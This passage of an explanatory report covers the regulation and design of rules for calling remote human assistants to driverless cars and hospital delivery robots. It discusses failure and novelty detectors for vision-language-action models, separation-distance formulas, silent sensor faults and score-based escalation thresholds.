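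On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also published a request that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigate these practices, and promised a bill covering where remote staff work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting. No such bill appears to have followed by early October. Markey's AV Safety Data Act, which would require companies to report mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries, dates from January, before the investigation.

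Representative Kevin Mullin has made a narrower proposal. KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026) reports that he announced the Autonomous Vehicle Emergency Response Coordination Act on 28 July, after robotaxis blocked traffic in San Francisco. The bill would create a 24-hour hotline to the companies and let local officials keep vehicles out of an emergency area. It would extend part of California's approach to the whole country, but would not set standards for how assistants respond to the vehicles.

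Federal law could also weaken the state rules. Smart Cities Dive describes a draft House bill that would bar states from regulating any automated vehicle with a safety case on file at NHTSA, though it might still allow rules for vehicles already in use. A California bill would go further than the DMV's rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing, describes new requirements for remote assistants, backed by civil penalties. It is too early to design around either proposal, but both are good reasons to keep staffing rules and time limits in settings that a company can change without rebuilding the vehicle's software.

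### How strict the rules should be

Almost all writers on remote assistance from outside the companies agree that it affects safety, but they disagree about how much a regulator should prescribe. The law professor Matthew Wansley argues for flexibility in *Backroom Drivers*, a forthcoming essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026). He accepts that relying on remote staff creates risks, because the connection can fail, a surge of requests can overwhelm them, and a tired or mistaken person can misjudge the scene. He wants regulators to expose unreasonable risks before they cause harm, but to leave companies to decide how to manage them. He proposes adversarial audits, simulated emergencies and orders that keep vehicles out of an emergency area.

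The argument for flexible rules is strong where nobody knows the right limit. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey acknowledges that no research has identified the delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous, so a legal maximum of 200 milliseconds would be little more than a guess. It might also lead a company to spend money on its network when its real problem was too few staff. A simulated emergency could reveal both network delays and understaffing.

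But an audit needs a standard for passing. Without one, if an inspector finds that vehicles wait 90 seconds for an answer during a simulated flood, the company can reply that 90 seconds is reasonable, and the inspector has little basis for disagreeing. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, recommends that companies develop, test and operate remote assistance as a safety-critical function until there is sufficient evidence that it introduces no safety risks. This would partly solve the problem by putting the burden of proof on the company, but somebody would still have to decide how much evidence is sufficient.

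In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who criticised the companies' secrecy about interventions, says robotaxi companies are repeating many of the military's early mistakes with drones, including relying on connections that may be slow or patchy. The Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*, an introduction to an interview with her, presents the discussion as evidence that state and federal regulation is urgently needed. If she is right, waiting for each company to learn the same lessons itself puts other road users at risk. However, drone crews often fly the aircraft, so the military's experience with delay is more relevant to Tesla's remote driving than to Waymo's question-and-answer system.

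Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, is more concerned with responsibility. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he responds to Waymo's description of an assistant's answer as just one additional input by pointing out that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. In his view, a person who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. He suggests that a car asking for help might count as SAE Level 2 for those tens of seconds, because it relies on a human, and then return to Level 4, which would raise questions about licences, jurisdiction and accountability. His test is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together, though he does not list binding rules.

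A Level 2 driver has to watch the road continuously, while a remote assistant may see a few camera pictures and a single question. Treating the assistant as a Level 2 driver could therefore place the blame on the person with the least information, even though the company chose the screen, the workload and the time limit. Accountability would work better if the company were held responsible for those choices. Current law doesn't settle the matter. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, a lawyer interviewed by Yoshida says that statutes which name the automated system as the driver leave remote assistance in a grey zone.

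The transport newsletter Changing Lanes defends remote assistance, arguing that a well-designed system should detect when a situation exceeds its competence and ask a person instead of guessing. If regulators ranked companies by how rarely their cars call for help, a company could improve its rank by having its cars guess more often. The cars would then make fewer needless requests but miss more necessary ones. A disclosure rule should therefore also cover how long vehicles waited for help, how often the answers were wrong, and what happened when nobody answered.

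These arguments support binding rules on disclosure, training and calls from emergency services now, and numerical limits on assistance later, once audits and simulations have produced the evidence for them. Regulators can require measurement and reporting before anyone knows the right limit. That uncertainty is also only a weak objection to California's 30-second rule, because a firefighter blocked by a robotaxi needs a quick answer whatever technology the car uses.

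### What remains for the designer to decide

Existing laws and standards leave most of the escalation rule unspecified. Each entry in the middle column applies only to the places and types of machine that the law or standard covers.

| Part of the design | What the rules fix | What the designer decides |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | EU Machinery Regulation: a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, with alerts | The layout of the screen, and how much to show in each tier |
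| What they may decide | EU Machinery Regulation: stop, start, or move to safety. Germany: clear a proposed manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle | Which movements need permission, and whether to allow remote driving where it is legal |
| When the machine calls | Germany: when it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule | All other triggers, the measurements behind them and their thresholds |
| How fast someone answers | California: 30 seconds for calls from emergency officials. UN Regulation No. 157: normally at least 10 seconds for a driver in the car | The deadline for answering the machine's own calls, and how soon an approval expires |
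| Machines per person | No fixed ratio | The ratio in each tier, and what happens when the staff are busy |
| What happens without an answer | Germany: a safe stop if the connection fails. EU Machinery Regulation: no operation without an active supervisory function | How long to wait, where to stop, and whom to call next |
| When supervision may relax | California: a minimum distance with a driver before testing without one | The evidence needed to relax a tier on a given route or during a trip |

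## Measuring novelty and impending failure

The law leaves most triggers to the designer, who must decide which measurements should bring a person in. An obvious candidate is *novelty*, meaning how much the current situation differs from those in which developers trained and tested the machine. The designer can list in advance what counts as new, have the machine measure novelty, or train software to predict failure directly.

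### Declared novelty

The simplest method is to check whether the machine has left its declared operational design domain. For a driverless car, that domain might include mapped streets, dry weather and daylight. For the hospital robots, it could include the corridors on their map, lighting above 100 lux, loads under 40 kg, and the tasks of carrying medicines, meals and linen. The robot compares each entry with a reading from its map, light sensor, load sensor or order system, and calls a person if any reading is out of range.

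This kind of rule is easy to audit. An inspector can dim the lights to 90 lux and see whether the robot calls, and the log will show which condition triggered the call. The rule also requires no training data.

But the list covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. If decorators hang clear plastic sheeting across a mapped corridor, the place, lighting, load and task all stay within range, and the robot may drive into the sheet. The hospital can add sheeting to the list afterwards, but catching other unlisted conditions requires a more general measure of novelty.

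### Measured novelty

A neural network turns each camera image into a long list of numbers before it produces a movement. Similar scenes tend to produce similar lists, so developers can treat each list as a point and measure how far the current point lies from those recorded on successful runs. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, *D*(*z*) = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)), where *z* is the current list, *μ* is the average list from those runs, and *Σ* is a matrix that records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

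Suppose the list has only two numbers. Both average 0 in familiar scenes and vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 3. A scene at (3, 3) has a distance of √(9 + 1), or about 3.2. A scene at (0, 6) has a distance of 2, even though it is further from the average in a straight line, because the second number varies more in familiar scenes.

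Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) applied this distance to vision-language-action models in *SentryVLA*. They computed it from the model's internal values just before it selects a movement, when those values reflect the image, the instruction and the arm's position together. When they used the arm's position alone, the distance was no better than guessing on tasks new to the detector.

Researchers usually evaluate such measures by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

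Another approach measures disagreement. Developers train several models on the same data from different random starting points. Because the models learn from the same data, they tend to give similar answers in familiar scenes but not in unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread of answers suggests novelty. Running several large models on one robot takes a lot of computing power, so a common substitute is to draw several movements from a single model and measure their spread. Even so, *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) found that drawing ten movements instead of one slowed two vision-language-action models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 by a factor of about 1.5 and π0-FAST by a factor of 2.2. The spread is also an unreliable guide. On four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Lyu and colleagues obtained ROC-AUCs between 0.51 and 0.70.

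Developers can also look for inconsistency between successive plans. Many of these models plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. If one plan has the gripper moving left at a given moment and the next has it moving right at that same moment, something may be wrong. Gu and colleagues tested an existing method called STAC on simulated tasks that were not used to train the detectors. It scored 0.85 with π0-FAST but only 0.48 with π0. On a real arm, a faster version that generates one plan per step scored 0.38, worse than guessing. Consistency is poor evidence of safety, because a robot can plan the same wrong movement every time.

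### Detectors that learn from robot runs

Four detectors for vision-language-action models appeared between June 2025 and August 2026, and all of them learn from recorded runs.

For SAFE, Gu and colleagues labelled each run only as a success or a failure, then trained a small network to predict the label from the model's internal numbers. The network scores each step in less than a millisecond, and one version adds up the scores over the run.

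*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) instead uses the uncertainty in π0-FAST's output. π0-FAST builds each movement from a series of coded units called tokens, choosing each from a set of possibilities with different probabilities. *INSIGHT* takes four measures of uncertainty for every token and feeds the whole series to a small network, which decides whether the robot should ask for help. Keeping the whole series seems to matter, because token uncertainty was close to useless on a real arm when Gu and colleagues reduced it to a single number per step.

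SentryVLA combines the Mahalanobis distance with a second network that predicts how far a movement will differ from a human expert's. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) keeps SAFE's design but adds runs with cluttered scenes, extra objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train it and set its threshold.

The table gives results for situations like those in the training data and for less familiar ones. F1 combines the share of failures found and the share of alarms that were correct into a score from 0 to 1.

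| Detector | Robots and simulators | Familiar situations | Unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (Gu and colleagues) | Franka arm, 13 tasks; LIBERO and SimplerEnv simulators | ROC-AUC 0.87 on the real arm | ROC-AUC 0.64 on the real arm |
| INSIGHT (Karli and colleagues) | xArm7 arm in a toy kitchen; LIBERO | Found 78% of the steps that needed help; 80% of its calls were correct | Found 43%; 73% of its calls were correct |
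| SentryVLA (Lyu and colleagues) | UR5 arm, six tasks; LIBERO | ROC-AUC 0.98, 0.57, 0.70 and 0.64 on four groups of simulated tasks | ROC-AUC 0.97, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.74 on the same groups |
| SAFECAST (Rajaprakash and colleagues) | Franka arm; LIBERO and its harder variant, LIBERO-Plus | The test used altered conditions only | F1 0.54 with π0 and 0.81 with π0-FAST on the real arm |

SAFE's fall from 0.87 to 0.64 is the most relevant result for a fleet operator, because the test used a real arm and tasks that were not in the training data. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks, which ranged from closing a drawer to unfolding a cloth, were so varied that their failures had no common pattern. In simulation, where the failures were more alike, SAFE averaged 0.78 on unseen tasks. False alarms also exceeded the intended rate on three of the five sets of tests.

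SentryVLA was almost perfect on tasks that differ in the object to pick up, but little better than guessing on tasks that differ in spatial layout. SAFE showed a similar pattern when Lyu and colleagues retested it on the same groups of tasks, so the difficulty probably lies in the tasks as much as in either detector. A high score on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

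INSIGHT's results depend on how people labelled the data. One version learned from steps that an expert had marked as needing help, while the other learned only from whether each run succeeded. The version trained on expert labels made 0.71 calls for help per successful run, compared with 0.12 for the other. But in familiar scenes, the version with fewer calls found 19% of the steps that needed help, while the expert-labelled version found 78%.

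The first version looks better in rearranged scenes when judged on whole runs instead of single steps. It called at least once in 91% of the failed runs, but the published averages imply that it also called in roughly half of the successful ones.

The SAFECAST results are harder to interpret. With π0 on the real arm, the extra data raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but a constant alarm, which always predicts failure, would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed. Even at its best threshold, SAFECAST stayed below 0.67. With π0-FAST, it beat the constant alarm by 0.81 to 0.77. In a hospital where ten trips in 5,000 need a person, a constant alarm would have an F1 of about 0.004, so F1 scores from runs that mostly fail are a poor guide to how a detector would perform in a working fleet.

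The same problem affects false alarms. In one simulated test with π0, Lyu and colleagues set a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance that flagged 156 of 259 failed runs and only three of 341 successful ones, so 98% of the alarms were correct. At the illustrative hospital, the same rates would catch about six of the ten trips that need a person each day and produce about 44 needless calls, so only about one call in eight would be correct. The staff could probably cope with 50 calls a day, which makes the four missed trips the bigger problem.

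### How early the warning comes

A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to act. For SAFE, people watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. In simulation, the detector often raised the alarm before that point. With π0-FAST, it flagged 40% of the failures after the very first step, when the arm had barely moved. Such an alarm probably reflects a task or starting position that the model handles badly. It would still be useful to a hospital, which could keep the robot at its base and send a porter instead.

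The version of INSIGHT trained on step-by-step labels first called for help after an average of 5.6 steps in failed runs, which lasted about 15 steps. The version trained on outcomes alone took 7.9. Both averages are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how long a person would have had before the failure.

Lyu and colleagues tested SentryVLA's timing on a real UR5 arm by placing an object out of reach. In all 20 trials without the detector, the arm ran into its limits and its built-in protection stopped it. With the detector, the arm halted earlier in 16 of 20 trials. The trials can't be used to estimate how often the detector raises false alarms, because the arm could not succeed in any of them.

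A hospital needs to know how many seconds pass between the alarm and the last moment when a person's response would still help. An operator in the illustrative Tier 1 has ten seconds to open the camera picture. If warnings usually come three seconds before a collision, the robot has to slow down by itself, even if the alarm has a high ROC-AUC.

### Why novelty is not danger

A foil balloon floating above an empty corridor looks strange to a robot but does no harm, while a robot may see only familiar scenes as it makes a potentially fatal mistake, such as taking one patient's medicines to another patient's bed.

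The test results show both kinds of mismatch. In the simulated test above, 103 of the 259 failed runs stayed below the novelty threshold. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure can miss failures in situations that resemble the demonstrations. They also tested FAIL-Detect, an earlier detector that learns only from successful runs and treats departures from them as suspect. On unseen tasks, it scored between 0.47 and 0.55 in three of the four LIBERO groups, so novelty was almost useless there for predicting whether the robot would fail.

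Gu and colleagues object to novelty alarms for a related reason. They argue that treating every unseen situation as a failure is too restrictive, because general-purpose models are built to attempt unfamiliar tasks and often succeed. A hospital often changes its posters, trolleys and Christmas decorations. If each change triggered a call, operators would soon learn to approve calls without looking.

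One alternative is to predict the error in the robot's next movement. To train SentryVLA's second network, Lyu and colleagues drew many possible movements from π0 in recorded scenes and measured each one's distance from the human expert's movement in the same scene. The network learned to predict a value that this distance should exceed only about a tenth of the time. Once trained, it doesn't need an expert's movement for comparison.

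As an alarm, this prediction did worse than the Mahalanobis distance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.76 on the UR5 arm against 0.91 for the distance. But the robot can also use it to choose between movements. When π0 generated ten movements and the robot carried out the one with the smallest predicted error, its success rate rose from 56% to 73% in simulation. On two real tasks, with changes to the lighting, camera angle and clutter, it rose from about 45% to about 67%. This may be the better use of the prediction, because a robot that avoids more failures by itself needs to call a person less often.

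Predicted error is also imperfect, because a movement can differ from the expert's and still be right. In the demonstrations, experts differed from one another by 0.27 on average, while π0 differed from the expert by only 0.16. A hospital robot that sensibly passed a bed on the unusual side could get a high error score. Neither novelty nor predicted error reflects who might get hurt, so the robot needs separate measurements of nearby people and physical contact.

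### Failed tasks and injuries

All four papers mainly count failed tasks, such as a missed grasp or a cup left in the wrong place, and most such failures injure nobody. Lyu and colleagues also recorded 65 cases in which the simulated robot reached an unsafe state, and their novelty threshold stopped all 65. This is encouraging, but with only 65 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 4.5% (at 95% confidence), even if future cases come from the same simulator.

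Labels based on task success can also hide danger. If a robot clips a patient's drip stand and then delivers lunch on time, the record shows a success. A detector trained on that record learns to treat the collision as normal. The hospital should therefore label safety separately from delivery, even though somebody then has to review trips that ended well.

Elapsed time can distort the results too. A LIBERO run ends when the robot succeeds, but a failed run continues to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would look perfect. Gu and colleagues prevented this by cutting all runs of a task to the same length before scoring them. A hospital would need to do the same, because a blocked delivery also takes longer than a normal one.

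The hardest failures to predict are those unlike anything in the training data. More varied examples help only sometimes. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that combining all the alterations they had devised generally worked less well than using only extra objects and reworded instructions. When Karli and colleagues added runs from rearranged scenes to INSIGHT's training data, the version trained on step-by-step labels became slightly less accurate. The physical tests involved robot arms handling small objects with no patients nearby, so a hospital that borrows these designs will have to measure its own detection rates.

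### Two signals on the hospital robot

The hospital robots could use both a novelty score and a failure score, taken from the network that plans their path. To get the novelty score, the developers divide the Mahalanobis distance by the value that 99% of successful trips stay below, so a score above 1 is unusual. To get the failure score, which runs from 0 to 1, they train a SAFE-style detector on past trips labelled by whether the robot needed a person. If robots needed a person on ten trips a day, the hospital would have 300 examples in a month, not far short of the 390 failed runs that Gu and colleagues recorded on their real robot arm. Most of the hospital's examples would be routine problems such as blocked lifts, and very few would be dangerous.

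All the scores in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | Novelty score | Failure score | Needs a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foil balloon above an empty corridor | 1.6 | 0.05 | No |
| Plastic sheeting across a corridor | 1.4 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Wheels slipping on a wet floor in a familiar corridor | 0.5 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Medicines on the way to the wrong patient | 0.3 | 0.05 | Yes |

With the novelty score alone, the robot would call about the balloon and miss the wet floor and the medicines. The failure score handles the balloon, the sheeting and the wet floor correctly, but only if earlier trips included similar trouble. The first time a robot encounters plastic sheeting, its failure score might be as low as 0.1, and only the novelty score would reveal a problem. Neither score can detect the wrong medicines; detecting them requires a barcode check at the bedside.

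The developers could merge the two scores into one. When Lyu and colleagues combined their distance and predicted error, ROC-AUC rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.94. Keeping the scores separate seems more useful in a control room, because an operator who sees "unfamiliar scene" can check whether the strange object matters, while one who sees "likely to fail" should check what the robot is about to do.

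## Measuring human presence and other danger signs

Besides novelty and likely failure, the robot has to measure where people are. Factories already use a method called *speed and separation monitoring*, in which a robot arm that shares its space with workers measures the distance to the nearest one and slows or stops when that distance becomes too short.

### The protective separation distance

The required distance is the shortest one at which the robot can still stop before contact, even if the person keeps walking towards it:

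*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *A*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. *T*ᵣ is the reaction time before the brakes act, *T*ₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and *B* is the distance it covers while braking. The allowance *A* covers how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, plus errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

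Suppose a hospital robot travels at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes to a stop in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 m, with allowances of 0.3 m. These numbers are illustrative. In the 0.4 seconds it takes to stop, a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m. The robot also covers 0.10 m before it starts braking. Adding these to the braking distance and the allowances gives a required distance of 1.19 m between them.

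If the robot brakes only when a remote supervisor tells it to, and the supervisor takes five seconds to react, the person walks 8 m in that time. The formula then gives a required distance of about 14 m, and the illustrative Tier 1 allows the operator twice as long to react. A person at close range must therefore trigger an automatic response first and human attention second. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to a robot that works in close contact with patients. Its safety requirements constrain the system's behaviour, so that safety depends less on a human acting at the right moment.

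The formula comes from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), it is now a binding part of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for industrial robot installations. The current edition of ISO 10218-2 (International Organization for Standardization, 2025) covers the method in clause 5.14.5 and the distance in Annex L.

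A hospital can borrow the calculation, but it can't use ISO 10218-2 to show that its delivery robots are safe, because that standard excludes healthcare, places open to the public and the movement of mobile platforms. The standard for driverless industrial trucks (ISO, 2023) excludes trucks in public zones and refers to ISO 13482. The current edition of ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots. In June 2026, ISO was still approving a replacement that covers commercial service robots but not medical applications. The new edition would probably cover robots that deliver meals, but a hospital might need a legal opinion on robots that carry medicines.

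### Slowing before stopping

A robot that drove at full speed until someone was 1.19 m away and then braked hard would be safe in theory, but it would alarm people in a corridor. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a gentler arrangement for factory arms, in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field close to the robot and a wider warning field around it. The robot runs at normal speed while the warning field is clear, slows in proportion as a person approaches, and stops when the person enters the protective field.

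If the hospital sets the inner boundary at 1.19 m and the outer one at 3 m, a person at 2.1 m is about halfway between them, so the robot travels at half speed. Slowing to 0.5 m/s also shortens the distance it needs to 0.79 m, with the same brakes. It could then pass a patient 0.9 m away at half speed, whereas a boundary fixed at 1.19 m would make it stop. The hospital should therefore recalculate the inner boundary as the robot's speed changes.

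The speed limit must also apply when a person is controlling the robot. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports safety tests of several robots for public places, including a humanoid Pepper robot intended for a library. Pepper's target speed was 0.3 m/s when it ran by itself. Under remote control it moved faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force, so in this case more human control made the robot more dangerous.

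### What the distance leaves out

The calculated distance is only as accurate as the speeds and times used in the formula. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses the same formula but assumes that people move at no more than 0.8 m/s, because the workspace is small. In the hospital, that assumption would cut the required distance to 0.87 m. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s would then reach the robot just before it stopped, even if every measurement were perfect.

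*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that functional safety standards require reaction times to be based on worst-case software delays and to allow for hardware faults. If the hospital's person detector usually takes 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5, the robot needs the distance for 0.5 seconds, which is 2.23 m.

Cautious assumptions can also make robots stop unnecessarily. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that this happens in standard systems because they assume a constant human speed, which makes their predictions inaccurate. The paper's alternative also measures the person's acceleration and predicts the smallest gap between the person and the robot while the robot stops. This should help when someone is already slowing down.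 It is less likely to help when a patient suddenly loses balance, because the patient's movement just beforehand gives little warning.

The walking-speed assumption does not hold for children. A child running at 3 m/s needs 1.75 m of clearance from the illustrative robot and may change direction without looking.

The measured distance can become almost meaningless if a patient falls. A person 1.7 m tall who falls towards a robot 1.3 m away can hit their head on it even if it has already stopped. The robot can also cause a fall by startling someone. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings (2025)* reports concerns from people involved in elder care that any unexpected fright could endanger residents. A robot approaching someone with a walking frame from behind should therefore slow down well before the formula requires it.

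The formula also works only for people the sensors can detect. In a factory, external observer systems built into the work cell do the monitoring, according to *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016). A delivery robot mostly has to rely on the sensors it carries, so it can't detect a nurse behind an open door. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012) describes a factory system with an added check for areas the scanners can't see. The hospital could similarly have the robot treat every blind corner as if someone were standing just behind it. The robot should then be moving no faster than 0.5 m/s when it is 0.79 m from the corner.

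Some people approach the robot on purpose. A nurse may want to collect medicines, a child may want to play, and a confused patient may try to take someone else's lunch. The distance is the same in all three cases, and the robot should stop immediately in each. Its next step should depend on what the person wants. A staff badge could unlock the drawer for the nurse, while the other two cases probably need a human to intervene.

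### Whether to count people, judge their vulnerability or measure distance

A robot's braking should depend on its distance from the nearest person, because that distance determines how much time it has to stop. A hospital robot has to stop for one patient a metre away, but not for 20 visitors ten metres away. A count of people would wrongly rank the visitors as the greater danger, and might also include people behind a glass wall.

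The number of people nearby still matters for supervision. People in a crowd hide one another from the sensors, approach from several directions and block the robot's way out. *Tangles* (2025) examines how people experience collisions with robots. It describes collisions as inevitable as delivery robots spread into crowded spaces, where robots designed to avoid every collision can get stuck. A high count is therefore a good reason to choose another route or ask an operator to watch. Hartmann and colleagues add that the new ISO 10218-2 requires the instruction handbook to state the number of persons for a separation monitoring system. The hospital should ask its supplier for the same figure, since a tracker that reliably follows two people may lose someone in a group of six.

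Vulnerability affects how much harm a collision causes. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes a second method, *power and force limiting*, which allows contact if the energy transferred stays below a limit for the body part. In a simple spring model, the maximum speed is *F*/√(*μk*), where *F* is the permitted force and *k* is the stiffness of the contact. The combined mass *μ* is the robot's mass times the body part's effective mass, divided by the sum of the two.

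Suppose a robot weighing 100 kg hits a leg with an effective mass of 75 kg, a permitted force of 130 N and a stiffness of 60,000 N/m. These illustrative values give a maximum speed of 0.08 m/s. A soft bumper that reduced the stiffness to 5,000 N/m would raise it to 0.28 m/s, still far below the robot's normal speed. If a frail patient can tolerate only half the force, the maximum speed halves. A heavy robot must therefore rely mainly on keeping its distance. The hospital can't copy the force limits in ISO 10218-2 unchanged, because they are meant for working adults.

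Vulnerability is hard to detect reliably with a camera. A patient recovering from a hip operation may look healthy, and a classifier that labels them as fit would remove protection they need. It would be safer to treat everyone as vulnerable by default, with wider margins on children's and elderly wards. The robot's distance from people would then set its immediate response, their assumed vulnerability would set the safety margin, and the number of people would help determine how much human attention the robot needs.

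### Other safety signals and how they fail silently

Some dangers show up in the robot's own condition or in what people do to it. Each signal below can fail silently, meaning its reading still looks normal after a fault. For example, a broken bumper switch may give the same reading as a working one that nobody has touched.

*Contact force* is the most direct sign that avoidance has failed. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish impact, after which the body part can move away, from clamping, which traps it. A detector that responds only to sudden peaks in force may miss a foot slowly trapped against a wall. A bumper also misses contact above or beside it, but it may still be the most dependable protection a robot has. In the library tests, Pepper detected most objects, but the testers considered its bumper critical because the bumper was safety-rated, meaning certified for protecting people,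 and the camera was not.

*Sensor disagreement* can reveal a fault before it causes an incident, for example when the camera detects a person and the laser scanner shows an empty corridor. It gives no warning when both sensors miss the same thing. The beam of a scanner mounted 20 cm above the floor passes over a fallen patient's arm, and a camera may miss the arm in poor light. In one of the public-space tests, a park-cleaning robot's visual detection missed the leg of a charcoal grill. Crutches and drip stands are similarly thin, so agreement between two sensors is only weak evidence that a path is clear.

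A *lost connection* is dangerous because the robot can no longer call an operator. The usual check is to send a short message at regular intervals and raise an alarm if the messages stop. This check doesn't detect frozen video if the messages keep arriving, and the operator can then approve a movement based on an old picture. The connection may also work in only one direction. Every picture and command therefore needs a time stamp, and the robot needs confirmation that its calls have arrived.

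A low battery is a danger sign because a robot without power may block a fire door or be unable to call for help. According to the American National Standards Institute, the driverless truck standard calls for brakes that engage when power is interrupted. These keep the truck from rolling away, but they don't ensure that it stops somewhere sensible. As the battery ages, the charge reading becomes unreliable without warning, so the display may show 30% until the robot climbs a ramp and the voltage collapses.

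*Repeated failed attempts* suggest that the robot is stuck, even if each attempt looks harmless. Software that counts failed attempts can miss this if it resets the count whenever the robot plans a new route. A robot could then alternate between two blocked corridors for an hour without the count rising above one. Measuring progress towards the destination would catch this.

A *command from a bystander or emergency worker* may convey a danger that no sensor can detect, such as a patient's oxygen tube caught under a wheel. A physical button is the simplest way to give one. In the public-space tests, a cleaning robot for a pedestrian underpass stopped immediately when someone pressed its button. But someone on the floor may not be able to reach a button. A robot may also fail to recognise a spoken "stop" in a noisy corridor or another language, and its log will then contain no record of the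 command. Anyone should be able to stop the robot, but only authorised people should be able to restart or redirect it.

Robots can't always report their own faults. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a robot that patrols a rehabilitation unit and sends alerts to nurses' phones about fallen patients and its own internal failures. But if its main computer freezes, it may be unable to send either alert, so the hospital needs some checks that run outside that computer. The triggers in the table are illustrative.

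| Signal | Trigger | Check for a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | Any bumper contact, or 20 N for half a second | Automatic switch test before each trip; weekly push test on every side |
| Sensor disagreement | Positions of a person differ by more than 0.5 m | Drive past thin, low and transparent test objects |
| Lost connection | No valid message for 1 second | Freeze the video or block one direction of the link |
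| Low battery | Too little charge to reach a bay and wait 30 minutes | Measure the battery's capacity under load each month |
| Repeated failed attempts | Less than 2 m of progress in 2 minutes | Block both routes to a destination |
| Bystander's command | Stop button or spoken "stop" | Staff press every button and give spoken commands in a noisy ward |

The more often the hospital runs these checks, the less time its robots drive without protection. Suppose each robot's bumper fails silently once every two years, so the fleet of 100 has 50 failures a year. With one check a day, a failure goes undetected for 12 hours on average, which adds up to 600 robot-hours a year without a working bumper. Each robot makes about 50 trips a day, so a check before every trip would reduce the total to about 12 hours.

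## Writing the escalation rule

The hospital robot now has about a dozen inputs, from a novelty score to a bumper switch, and the escalation rule has to turn them into one tier. Combining them is the hard part, because two mild readings may together warrant a higher tier, and one alarming reading can be masked by normal ones.

### Adding the signals up

The obvious method is a weighted sum. Suppose the designers score novelty *n*, human presence *h* and faults *f* from 0 to 1, and the robot calls a person when

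0.5*n* + 0.3*h* + 0.2*f* ≥ 0.5

The robot then touches a patient in a corridor it uses every day. Novelty is 0.1, human presence is 1.0 and nothing is broken. The total is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.35, so the robot does not call anyone.

Adjusting the numbers doesn't help much. At a threshold of 0.3, the contact triggers a call, but a complete fault in the same corridor with nobody nearby scores only 0.25. At 0.2, the fault triggers a call too, but so does a mildly unfamiliar scene with a novelty of 0.4, no people and no faults. A signal can trigger a call by itself only if its weight is at least as high as the threshold. Once every weight is that high, two half-strength readings are also enough to trigger a call.

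Sums do have the advantage of counting several small problems together. A patient whose pulse, breathing and temperature are all slightly abnormal may be in more trouble than one with a single abnormal reading. Under the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospitals already use, nurses give each vital sign 0 to 3 points and add up the points. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) cites reviews that found such totals better at identifying deteriorating patients than systems that treat each sign separately.

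The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) also gives a single extreme reading its own trigger for an urgent review by ward staff, because such a reading scores only 3 and an urgent response normally starts at a total of 5. NEWS's designers expected these cases to be very unusual.

In practice, they may be common. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025) studied 511 frail older patients in three Belgian hospitals. The total alone would have produced 523 alerts and caught 30.3% of the sets of readings taken in the 12 hours before a patient deteriorated. Adding the separate trigger would have raised the number of alerts to 879 and the share caught to 35.7%. By these figures, only about one in ten of the 356 extra alerts was correct, probably in part because NEWS fits frail patients poorly.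 For their own adapted score, Baeyens and colleagues recommend that nurses respond to a single extreme reading by rechecking all the vital signs at once, instead of calling a doctor.

### Taking the highest tier

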